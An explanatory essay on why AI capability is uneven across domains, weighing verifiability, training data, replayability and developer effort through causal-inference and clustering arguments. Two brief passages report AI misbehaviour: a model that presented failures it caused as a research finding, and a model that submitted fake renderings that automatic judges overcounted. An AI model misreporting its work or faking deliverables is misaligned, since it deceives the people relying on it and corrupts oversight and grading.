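# Why it is hard to tell what causes uneven AI capability across domains

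## Uneven AI capability and its proposed causes

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, do some kinds of work far better than others. By late 2026 the best of them had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and were writing much of the code that programmers used to write by hand. The journalist Timothy B. Lee observed in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026) that lawyers, architects and salespeople use the same models, but their professions have changed much less. Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness". A domain is a kind of work treated as one case, such as competition mathematics, programming or law, and a system's capability profile is its performance in each of a set of domains.

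People have proposed several explanations for why AI is more capable in mathematics and programming than in fields such as law. Answers in mathematics and programming are easy to check, the internet has a lot of material on both, models can practise them with few resources, and developers have invested money in them. What to expect next depends partly on which of these matters most. If ease of checking matters most, AI should improve at legal work once somebody finds a way to score it automatically, whereas if money matters most, it should improve once a developer decides to spend on it.

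### The profile in late 2026

AI models score close to the maximum on some mathematics tests. According to OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, the model, since succeeded by GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 98% on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new model had taken 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The same model helped Anthropic's engineers with software migrations that they considered infeasible without it.

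Leading models differ in which domains they are strongest in. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compared models on two indices from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Mathematics is equally checkable for both companies, so this reversal would have to come from something they did differently. The three-point gap on software is small, though, and both companies have since released newer models.

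Some of the best evidence about where AI is weaker comes from tests on real jobs. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standard for employees. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, which is still a failing result because a manager would have sent the work back. The models did better at coding and data analysis and worse at tasks that require judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models under test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two newer models and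 four others, and none met the employee standard.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as 3D modelling and architecture. It counts a project as automated if a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report from 新智元. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, singles out the index as one where Fable 5.2 has since made a large gain.

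Some low scores are weak evidence of low capability. In *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), the best model scored 12% on a benchmark of 11 valuable domains, and nearly every model scored zero on finance and law. The researchers built the tasks to be hard for current models, and safety filters lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. A zero in law next to a higher score in chip design may only mean that the legal tasks were harder.

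AI capability is uneven even within programming. OpenAI measured its own agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to the figures in Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. An average score for programming would hide that difference. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, says the remaining gaps are in taste and judgment, no longer in simple errors. He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless. The model fixed such problems within minutes once he pointed them out, but it had not noticed them itself.

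A score of 98% on one test and 12% on another cannot go on the same chart as they stand. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose to measure each score against people:

z = (x − μ) / σ

In the formula z = (x − μ)/σ, x is the model's score on a task, μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation, so z is the number of standard deviations by which the model beats or trails the average person. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of z across tasks, with z capped at a limit such as 3 in either direction so that one superhuman score cannot dominate the result. A model that beats people by the same number of standard deviations on every task has an index of 0.

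The worked example uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model now long out of date. It scored 13.20 on a mathematics competition where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, which gives z = 1.99. On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41%, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which gives z = −1.02. The index for the two tasks is 1.50. For the next model, Gemini 3 Pro, the index was 0.91, mostly because its visual reasoning caught up.

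The choice of human baseline strongly affects how jagged the model looks. In this example, the mathematics baseline is a group of experts, while the puzzle baseline is people in general. If the mathematics baseline were ordinary adults, the same score would give a higher z, and the same model would look more jagged.

### One step of training with a checker

The most popular explanation of uneven capability starts from how developers train these models. In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing. In a later stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts tasks and a verifier scores the attempts. The verifier can be a test, a program, another model or a person.

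For example, a model might write eight solutions to a competition problem whose correct answer is 204. A checking program compares the final number in each solution with 204, and two match. Those two get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the average reward is 0.25. In a common version of the method, each solution's weight is its reward minus that average, which gives +0.75 for each match and −0.25 for each of the others. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the two matching solutions slightly more likely and the text of the other six slightly less likely. It repeats this over many problems. Because this checker compares only the final number, a solution that reached 204 by a lucky mistake gets the same +0.75 as a sound one.

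If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. So the method needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. If its chance of solving a problem is p, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^8. This is 90% for p = 0.25 but under 8% for p = 0.01, in which case the model learns nothing from most rounds of practice.

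Automatic checking is appealing because it scales. Helen Toner explained in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* (2025) that with human graders, a model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay people to grade, and difficult work needs specialists, who are slow and expensive. When a program does the grading, the main limit is computing power.

### Verifiability as the explanation

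Verifiability is how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can check an answer. In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei turned it into a general claim, which he called "verifier's law", in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions:

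1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond a simple pass or fail.

Wei's example of a problem that meets all five is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of unit size. Google's AlphaEvolve works on such problems by generating many candidate solutions, scoring them and building on the best.

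"Proportional" is best read loosely, since Wei gives no scale for either quantity. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have so far solved them. But he also notes that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would be unlikely to become popular. This weakens his evidence, because if hard-to-check benchmarks are rare, there is almost nothing to compare the solved ones with, and models might have done just as well on the benchmarks that nobody built.

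Being easy to check is different from having a definite answer. Toner's example is a chemical synthesis, which either works or doesn't, but finding out takes a laboratory. A poem that must satisfy a list of constraints has no single right answer, but the constraints are easy to check. How easy a task is to check also depends partly on work people have done. Once someone has written an answer key for a competition problem or thorough tests for a program, checking becomes trivial, so developers can create verifiers where none existed.

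The fourth condition is the hardest to meet outside mathematics and code. Toner describes the obvious workaround of having one language model grade another, but notes that nothing guarantees the grade will track what the developer cares about. The Remote Labor Index tried this as a substitute for human reviewers. 新智元 reported that its automatic judges, which were calibrated on older models, overstated the newer GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake renderings, which a reviewer could catch only by opening the model file and looking at the geometry. If a judge like this had been the verifier in training, it could have rewarded the fake renderings.

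Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in November 2025. He called verifiability the most predictive feature of what AI can automate, and tied it to how much a system can practise a task. Practice requires an environment that is resettable (the system can start a new attempt from the beginning), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* contrasts verifiable tasks with writing and consulting, where developers have no clean metric to optimise.

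Karpathy and Wei are usually cited for the same idea, but they mean slightly different things. Wei's conditions all concern how answers are checked. Only the last of Karpathy's three conditions does, while the other two concern how easily a model can try again. A study that found faster progress in domains that are "verifiable" in Karpathy's sense would not show whether the checking or the retrying caused it.

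### The rival causes

Pre-training exposure is the amount of material from a domain that a model saw before reinforcement learning began. Public code, textbooks and worked solutions are plentiful, while notes from an architect's meetings with a client are mostly unpublished. Exposure can raise performance directly, because the model has more to imitate. It can also help the model learn more from reinforcement learning, by the arithmetic above. A model that has seen enough to succeed a quarter of the time can learn from almost every batch of eight attempts, while one that succeeds 1% of the time can learn from very few. These two effects are hard to tell apart in a finished model.

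Replayability is how easily a developer can run many attempts from the same starting state. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls it "grindability". Timothy B. Lee bases his explanation on a similar idea from robotics, the sim-to-real gap, which is the difference between a simulation and the real world. The company Figure taught robots to walk in simulation, collecting years' worth of practice in a few hours, because a floor is easy to simulate. Hammering a nail is much harder to simulate, since small errors in the simulated forces between hand and hammer can lead the robot to learn a grip that fails on a real hammer. Programming languages have exact rules, so practice transfers well to real programs, but most office work involves other people, whom nobody can simulate well. Replayability differs from verifiability. In sales, for example, it is easy to check whether a customer signed the contract,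 but no one can put the same customer back in the same state and try a different pitch a thousand times.

Training effort is the compute, data, training environments and staff time that a developer devotes to a domain. Developers have an obvious reason to devote more to commercially valuable domains, and these differences in effort, rather than the nature of the work, may explain part of the uneven capability. Toner's short answer is that reasoning models are good at mathematics and code because their developers trained them heavily on both. She thinks developers chose these domains mainly because the work can be graded automatically, but she lists other reasons: coding sells well, AI companies employ many people who understand it, and success at something widely seen as difficult impresses the public.

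The nature of a task may affect how well AI does it, however much training a model gets. One possible cause is reliance on perception. Morris and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the old observation that high-level reasoning takes machines relatively little computation and low-level perception takes a great deal. Operating a computer through its screen relies on perception, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, at roughly 40 minutes a task. Task length may also matter, because a longer task gives a model more chances to go wrong. The evidence for this is mixed. In programming, tasks that take people longer do tend to be harder for AI, but on the Remote Labor Index human working time did not predict difficulty. A third possible cause is missing context, the things an employee knows but nobody wrote down. Mollick had this problem with the Auden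 course and could not always tell whether the model lacked taste or he had failed to say what he wanted.

Any of these causes can also act across domains. Toner points out that models seem to pick up habits from mathematics and code, such as checking their own work and breaking a problem into parts, that are useful almost everywhere. Anthropic, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says Fable 5.2 became substantially better at controlling physical robots, even on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. If that is right, a domain can improve without its own checker, practice or budget.

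### Why programming supports every explanation

Programming is the success story that most of these accounts begin with, and it does well on nearly all of them at once.

| Proposed cause | How programming rates | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifiability | High | Automatic tests show quickly whether a program works |
| Pre-training exposure | High | Public code and discussion of it are plentiful |
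| Replayability | High | A fresh copy of the same files costs almost nothing |
| Training effort | High | Coding sells well and developers have the expertise in-house |
| Nature of the task | Mixed to high | The work is mostly text, but large projects are long and depend on unwritten context |

Verifiability, data and money could each explain AI's success at programming, so that success gives little reason to prefer one explanation over the others. Four terms from statistics describe what can go wrong when choosing among them.

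A causal answer is identified if the available data, with stated assumptions, would single it out given an unlimited sample. Suppose every domain were either high on all five rows, like programming, or low on all five. A researcher could then collect data on a million domains and still not know which row mattered.

Collinearity is the milder and more common problem. The proposed causes are strongly but not perfectly correlated, so estimates of their separate effects are imprecise because they depend on the few domains that don't follow the usual pattern. More such domains would help, whereas in the all-or-nothing case above they would not exist.

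Commercial value could be a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause (how easily work can be checked) and the outcome (how well AI does it). Businesses that depend on software pay for thorough test suites, which make code easier to check. They also pay for AI that writes code, which leads AI developers to train their models more heavily on coding. AI would then be stronger in checkable domains even if checking contributed nothing.

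Reverse causation occurs when the outcome influences the supposed cause. A model that happens to be good at programming attracts paying programmers, and their money can fund more training on programming. A chart of training effort against capability would slope upward whether the capability or the effort came first.

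## Stating the causal question precisely

The question of whether verifiability makes AI more capable has at least two readings. It could be about what would happen if a domain became easier to check while developers kept training exactly as before, or if they noticed and changed their plans. The answers can differ a great deal. A causal diagram, which has a box for each factor and an arrow wherever one factor influences another, helps to distinguish the two readings. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, define an arrow from A to B to mean that if A had been different, the expected value or probability of B would have been different too.

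### The diagram in words

Five boxes are enough for most of the argument: verifiability, pre-training exposure, commercial value, training effort and capability. Seven arrows connect them.

- Verifiability → capability: with the same compute, a more accurate reward teaches the model more.
- Verifiability → training effort: developers spend more where a program can do the grading.
- Training effort → capability: more practice makes the model better.
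- Pre-training exposure → capability: the model has more to imitate.
- Pre-training exposure → training effort: developers prefer domains where the model already succeeds often enough to learn.
- Commercial value → training effort: developers spend more where customers pay more.
- Commercial value → verifiability: businesses pay for tests and answer keys in work that matters to them.

Both the arrows and the missing arrows are hypotheses. There is no arrow directly from commercial value to capability, because money improves a model only when a developer spends it on training. Someone could reasonably add an arrow from commercial value to pre-training exposure, since companies publish a lot of code. Replayability would need its own box, with mostly the same arrows as verifiability. Success probably also attracts investment, but showing that would require separate boxes for each year.

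Some evidence concerns the causal links involving training effort. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. These models write out intermediate steps before answering, and they came with heavier use of reinforcement learning. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers had explicitly targeted both fields, as Epoch AI points out, and answers in them are also easy to check.

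WeirdML was the measure that did not speed up. This benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, with no external tools. A program can score this work too, so automatic checking alone does not explain the difference. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on this kind of setup, which would point to effort as an explanation. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change in the trend.

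### Training effort as a mediator and as a confounder

Suppose someone writes a reliable automatic grader for tax returns. Developers notice, buy compute and practice tasks for tax work, and their models improve. Training effort is a mediator here, a factor through which verifiability produces part of its effect. The grader caused the improvement, so comparing domains that received equal effort would leave out part of the grader's effect.

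If tax work is very profitable, commercial value can instead act as a confounder, as it could in programming, by leading accounting firms to build graders and AI developers to train on tax returns. Commercial value then affects capability through training effort, so comparing domains at equal effort removes this confounding, just as adjusting for a confounder would. Effort is itself a confounder if the developer's training budget pays for the graders, because effort then affects both verifiability and capability.

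Both stories can be true of the same domain. Comparing domains at equal effort would then remove a real part of the effect along with the misleading part of the association. The diagram suggests estimating the full effect of verifiability by comparing domains of equal commercial value and letting effort vary.

Matching domains on training effort is not enough, even to estimate the effect of verifiability at equal effort. Two domains might receive the same heavy training, one because it was easy to check and the other because the model had already read so much about it. The second domain, which is hard to check, has a head start from that reading, so the comparison makes verifiability look less useful than it is. Igelström and colleagues call a variable with two causes, like effort here, a collider, and warn that holding one fixed can create an association between its causes. In this diagram,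 the remedy is to match the domains on pre-training exposure as well.

### Total and direct effects

The total effect of verifiability is the difference in capability between making a domain easy to check and leaving it hard to check, with developers free to respond. The controlled direct effect is the same difference with training effort held at a stated level:

total effect = E(capability if easy to check) − E(capability if hard to check)

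direct effect at effort e = E(capability if easy to check and effort is e) − E(capability if hard to check and effort is e)

E stands for the average over domains. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses a medical example to show why both quantities are useful. A drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. Someone deciding whether the drug benefits the population, given how people actually use aspirin, needs the total effect. To decide whether to encourage aspirin during treatment, they need the drug's direct effect with and without aspirin.

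A forecaster who wants to know what will happen to legal AI after someone builds a good grader for contracts needs the total effect, because developers will respond to the grader and the forecast should include their response. If nothing is going to change and the forecaster only wants to guess which domains will be strong next year, the plain association may be enough.

A developer chooses its own training effort. If it has a fixed budget for contract work and is wondering whether a grader would help, it needs to know the grader's direct effect at the level of effort it can afford. It also needs to know the effect of effort itself, because it could spend the grader money on more compute instead.

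Which effect a policy maker needs to know depends on the policy. A government that pays for public graders in medicine and leaves companies free to react needs to know the total effect. If it instead gives researchers in every field the same amount of compute, it fixes the effort, so it needs to know the direct effect at that amount.

Some policies would break a link in the diagram without holding any variable fixed. For example, a rule might stop developers from moving money towards a domain just because it had become easy to check, while leaving them free to fund it for other reasons. The relevant measure is then what Pearl calls the natural direct effect, which holds each domain's effort at the level it would have had if the domain had stayed hard to check. According to *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, an experiment could in principle measure a controlled direct effect but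 not a natural one. Pearl's reason is that measuring a natural effect would require observing the same person both treated and untreated. A developer can come closer to this by training two copies of the same model, but nobody can rerun the industry's spending decisions.

All these definitions require "easy to check" to mean one thing. An answer key, a set of software tests and a language model acting as judge all make checking easier, but they may have quite different effects on training. Igelström and colleagues note that a study that groups them together estimates an average of those effects. That average may not predict the effect of any one of them well.

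### Three worlds with the same chart

An example with invented numbers shows how little we can learn about causes from the association between verifiability and capability. In this example, each quantity is measured in standard deviations across domains, and the effects add up.

In the effort world, verifiability has a direct effect of 0.20 on capability. It also raises training effort by 0.70, and each unit of effort raises capability by 0.60. The total effect is 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.62. In the checking world, the direct effect is 0.62 and effort has no effect on capability, although developers still put more effort into checkable domains.

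A chart of capability against verifiability has a slope of 0.62 in both worlds. If one domain is two standard deviations more verifiable than another, AI capability in it is on average 1.24 standard deviations higher. If every domain received equal effort, that gap would shrink to 0.40 in the effort world but stay at 1.24 in the checking world. A forecaster could use the same slope in both worlds, but a developer with a fixed budget should make different decisions in each.

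A confounder can produce the same slope even if verifiability has no effect on capability. In the money world, commercial value raises verifiability by 0.875 and training effort by 0.80, and effort raises capability by 0.886. The association between verifiability and effort is again 0.875 × 0.80 = 0.70, and the association between verifiability and capability is 0.70 × 0.886 = 0.62. However, adding a new grader in this world would not change capability.

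| | Effort world | Checking world | Money world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct effect of verifiability | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Total effect of verifiability | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Association of verifiability with capability | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Association of effort with capability | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.89 |

A researcher who knew only how verifiable each domain is and how well AI performs in it could not tell these worlds apart. A record of training effort would help, because domains that received more effort than their verifiability predicts would do better than expected in the effort world but not in the checking world. The researcher would also need a record of commercial value to learn whether it or verifiability attracted the effort. Outsiders can find some evidence of commercial value, but developers rarely publish what they spend on each domain.

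### Why no single share is due to verifiability

People often want to know what percentage of AI's lead in programming comes from verifiability. In the effort world this is easy to answer because the effects add up, with 0.20 of the 0.62 direct and 0.42 running through effort. The effects probably don't add up this way in real training, because a large amount of practice and a grader that can tell good attempts from bad are each of little use without the other. Statisticians say that causes interact when the effect of one depends on the level of another.

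In this invented example, capability is the length of task a model can handle, in minutes of human working time:

| | Little training effort | Heavy training effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard to check | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Easy to check | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |

Going from the worst case to the best adds 50 minutes. Improving verifiability accounts for 10 of those minutes (20%) if it happens before training effort increases, and 30 (60%) if it happens after. The direct effect of verifiability is therefore 10 minutes at low effort and 30 at high effort, and the two figures are equally correct.

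Measuring what would be lost without each cause doesn't show how to divide the credit, because the losses can add up to more than 100%. Starting from 60 minutes, removing easy checking loses 30 of the 50 minutes gained (60%) and removing heavy training loses 40 (80%), for a total of 140%. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they attribute cases of a disease to its causes. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which two exposures account for 16.7% and 37.5% of cases separately but only about 44% together, even though no one in the population has both exposures. So it would be a mistake to subtract verifiability's share from 100% and credit the rest to money and data.

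Verifiability's share of the gain also depends on the scale used to measure capability. In the table, easy checking doubles the length of task at either level of effort, and heavy training triples it whether or not the work is easy to check. If capability is measured in doublings of task length instead of minutes, easy checking adds 1 doubling and heavy training adds about 1.6, regardless of which comes first. Verifiability then accounts for 39% of the combined gain. This share is definite only because the table's invented effects multiply exactly. Igelström and colleagues note that when two factors both influence an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both.

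The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the classic version of this argument, about genes and environments, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). He imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can fairly compare their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick would not show who contributed more.

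Researchers usually avoid this problem by asking how much of the variation between cases goes with differences in each factor. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which cases are in the sample. Suppose 20 domains follow the table above, with five in each cell. Effort then accounts for 64% of the variance in minutes, verifiability for 29% and their interaction for 7%. Now suppose developers become richer and train heavily on 18 of the 20, so that each right-hand cell has nine domains and each left-hand cell has one. Effort's share drops to 28% and verifiability's rises to 69%, even though heavy training still triples the length of task in every domain. If developers trained heavily on all 20, effort would account for none of the variance.

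Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the "norm of reaction" instead, the table of outcomes for every combination of genes and environment. The table of minutes is a small norm of reaction for AI training. He accepted that the analysis of variance does recover how the causes work in one case, when their effects add up exactly. He saw no good reason to assume this in genetics. A small measured interaction is weak evidence that effects add up, because a sample from a narrow range of conditions tends to understate the interaction over the whole range.

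Northcott agrees with Lewontin that the analysis of variance is a poor measure of causal strength and proposes a replacement. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples do not clearly distinguish effects from measurable factors. The distinction matters for AI too. Models do better in programming than in law, which is an observed difference between domains. The effort needed to check an answer in each domain is a measurable factor, and connecting it to the difference in performance requires a further argument.

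### Level or growth

The puzzle also depends on what "more capable" means. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human professional takes to do tasks that the model completes with 50% probability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) identifies linking AI performance to this external scale as the method's key idea. The scale lets us compare a mathematics contest with an office task, at least where longer tasks are harder for AI.

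In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the idea to nine existing benchmarks. METR fitted a curve on which a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When it had only an overall score for a benchmark, it assumed a slope of about 0.6, the average from its own software tests. With that slope, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about 77% of 15-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

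| Group | Level in 2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software and reasoning | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar to software and reasoning |
| Tesla self-driving | On a different measure | Doubling about every 20 months |

Computer use needs a special explanation if the outcome is the level of capability, but not if it is growth, where self-driving is the exception. The gap in level was a factor of 40 to 100, or 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which amounts to a delay of roughly two years at four months per doubling. We would expect a delay followed by equal growth if developers had started serious training on computer use later. Trouble with perception could also have produced it, and METR cites a finding from OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, that 75% of failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks.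 Verifiability is a less natural explanation, because these benchmarks already come with a way to score answers.

The comparison covers nine benchmarks of mostly checkable work, so it provides little evidence about work that is hard to check. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can easily train on similar ones. METR also had little detailed data on computer use. For questions about videos, it found that length barely predicted difficulty, so a time horizon made little sense for them.

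AI models have since become much better at using computers. People succeed on about 72% of the original OSWorld tasks, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026. But the tasks are easy, and Epoch AI's *OSWorld* found that most take a person only a few minutes and that many don't need a graphical interface.

Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a separate, harder benchmark of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 5 fully completes 44% of the tasks and scores 78% with partial credit. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which would be far above Opus 5's score if it measures full completion but below it if it includes partial credit. If every task took the median time, METR's curve would give Opus 5 a horizon of about an hour and a quarter, whereas METR's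 2025 figures imply a few minutes at most. The benchmarks differ, so this comparison indicates progress only roughly.

The software time horizon has also grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's updated estimate that it has doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 196 days over 2019–2025. The newest models are beyond the test's reliable range, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. So it is unclear whether the software horizon is still 40 to 100 times as long as the one for computer use.

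Researchers have also applied the method to cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, against 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. Two later models were well above that trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, at 50% reliability. These similar rates do little to tell the proposed causes apart, because cybersecurity and programming need similar skills and their results are similarly easy to check.

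The best recent figure for self-driving comes from a personal blog post, Roth's *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, which uses records that Tesla owners submit voluntarily. It estimates about 1,950 miles between critical disengagements in June 2026, doubling roughly every 12 months. That is faster than METR's estimate of 20 months but still much slower than software. The trend rests on six data points and gives the latest the most weight. The measure is also fragile. One version appeared to reach 9,300 city miles based on a few early drives, but the figure fell sharply as more people used that version.

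The mathematics and software indices used earlier to compare GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 cannot show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the scaling makes all the indices rise at the same overall pace. They can still show that one model is unusually good at mathematics for its general ability.

Verifiability can also affect the measurement itself. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes AI completing some easily checked software projects that would take people months or years. METR's software tasks also have success criteria that a program can check, and METR found that performance drops substantially when the scoring is holistic. A researcher who scored programming with automatic tests and law with expert review could therefore find a gap between them even if models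 were equally good at both.

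## Counting how many independent domains there are

If a study compares AI's performance on 1,200 tasks from six domains, and verifiability differs between the domains but not within them, the study has only six cases of different verifiability, despite the large number of tasks.

A case is independent if it meets two conditions. First, the supposed cause could have been different in that case while staying the same in the others. Second, the case's outcome adds information that the other outcomes don't already give. Two programming tasks with the same kind of automatic test fail the first condition. They usually fail the second too, because anything else that makes AI good at programming, such as plentiful public code, helps with both.

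### Why 1,200 tasks can amount to six cases

Statisticians call a group of related observations a cluster. The design effect measures how much information the relatedness costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks in each domain, and ρ is the correlation between two tasks from the same domain after allowing for the supposed cause. If ρ is 0.3, then 30% of the remaining variation between tasks is common to the whole domain. With 200 tasks in each of six domains, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.3 = 60.7, so the 1,200 tasks are equivalent to 1,200 / 60.7, or about 19.8, independent tasks. Adding more tasks to the same six domains barely helps, since 12,000 tasks would be equivalent to about 19.98 independent tasks, and the upper limit is 6 / 0.3 = 20.

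The figure of 20 isn't a count of cases either, because a predictor that is the same for every task in a domain still takes only six values. The researcher also has to judge from those six domains how much domains differ for other reasons.

*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) gives the same expression as the factor by which the classic formula can understate the variance of an estimate. A researcher who treated the 1,200 tasks as independent would therefore report a standard error too small by a factor of √60.7, or 7.8. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb illustrate the problem with the effect of state minimum wages on American teenagers. When they treated each teenager as an independent case, higher minimum wages were associated with lower employment, with a p-value below one in a million. When they clustered the data by state, that association was not significant at any conventional level, though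 the association between minimum wages and school enrollment remained significant.

MacKinnon and colleagues reject any fixed threshold for how many clusters are enough. The usual methods can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in bad ones. For six domains, the conventional adjustment requires an estimate to be 2.57 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, but MacKinnon and colleagues warn that such adjustments are often too lenient when there are few clusters. The problem is worse if only one cluster has the supposed cause, as when programming is the only checkable domain in a study. The standard error can then easily be too small by a factor of five or more, even with a method designed for clustered data.

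Medical researchers often make this mistake too. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* classified 64 of 99 trials as at risk of too many false positives. Of these, 50 analysed individuals from fewer than 40 clusters without reporting a suitable correction.

### The smallest possible p-value

Suppose AI does better in each of three easy-to-check domains than in any of three hard-to-check ones. A permutation test compares this result with those from every other way of labelling three of the six domains "easy to check". There are 6! / (3! × 3!) = 20 possible labellings, and only one gives that label to the three best domains. The one-sided p-value, the share of labellings that give a pattern at least this strong, is therefore 1/20 = 0.05. A larger performance gap or more tasks per domain cannot lower it. A two-sided test also counts an equally strong pattern in the opposite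 direction, which doubles the p-value to 0.10.

| Easy and hard domains | Possible splits | Lowest one-sided p-value | Lowest two-sided p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

Eight domains, four easy to check and four hard to check, are enough for a convincing p-value, but only if the pattern is nearly perfect. If the weakest easy-to-check domain falls just below the strongest hard-to-check one, a rank test gives 2/70 = 0.029 one-sided and 0.057 two-sided. Medical trial planners use similar arithmetic. *School-Based Sexual and Reproductive Health Services for Prevention of Adolescent Pregnancy*, a trial in Uganda, cites four clusters per arm as the minimum for significance at the 5% level, because with three per arm even a perfect separation could occur by chance.

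Some tests are designed for very few clusters. *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* (2018) considers as few as three treated and three untreated clusters, and *Randomization Inference* (2024) covers tests that are approximately valid when a small number of clusters, such as villages or schools, each contain many observations. These tests need stronger assumptions. MacKinnon and colleagues note that some well-known methods for a few large clusters require the dependence within each cluster to fade quickly, which rules out a shock that affects the whole cluster. AI domains probably have such shocks. For example, a developer's decision to buy thousands of programming exercises could raise performance across programming.

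A low p-value also wouldn't show what caused the pattern. MacKinnon and colleagues note that permutation tests are not exact when the treatment isn't random. Here, no one randomly assigned which domains would be easy to check. With eight domains and a perfect pattern, coincidence would be unlikely, but differences in data or funding could explain the pattern as easily as differences in how easy the domains are to check.

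### Splitting domains and Galton's problem

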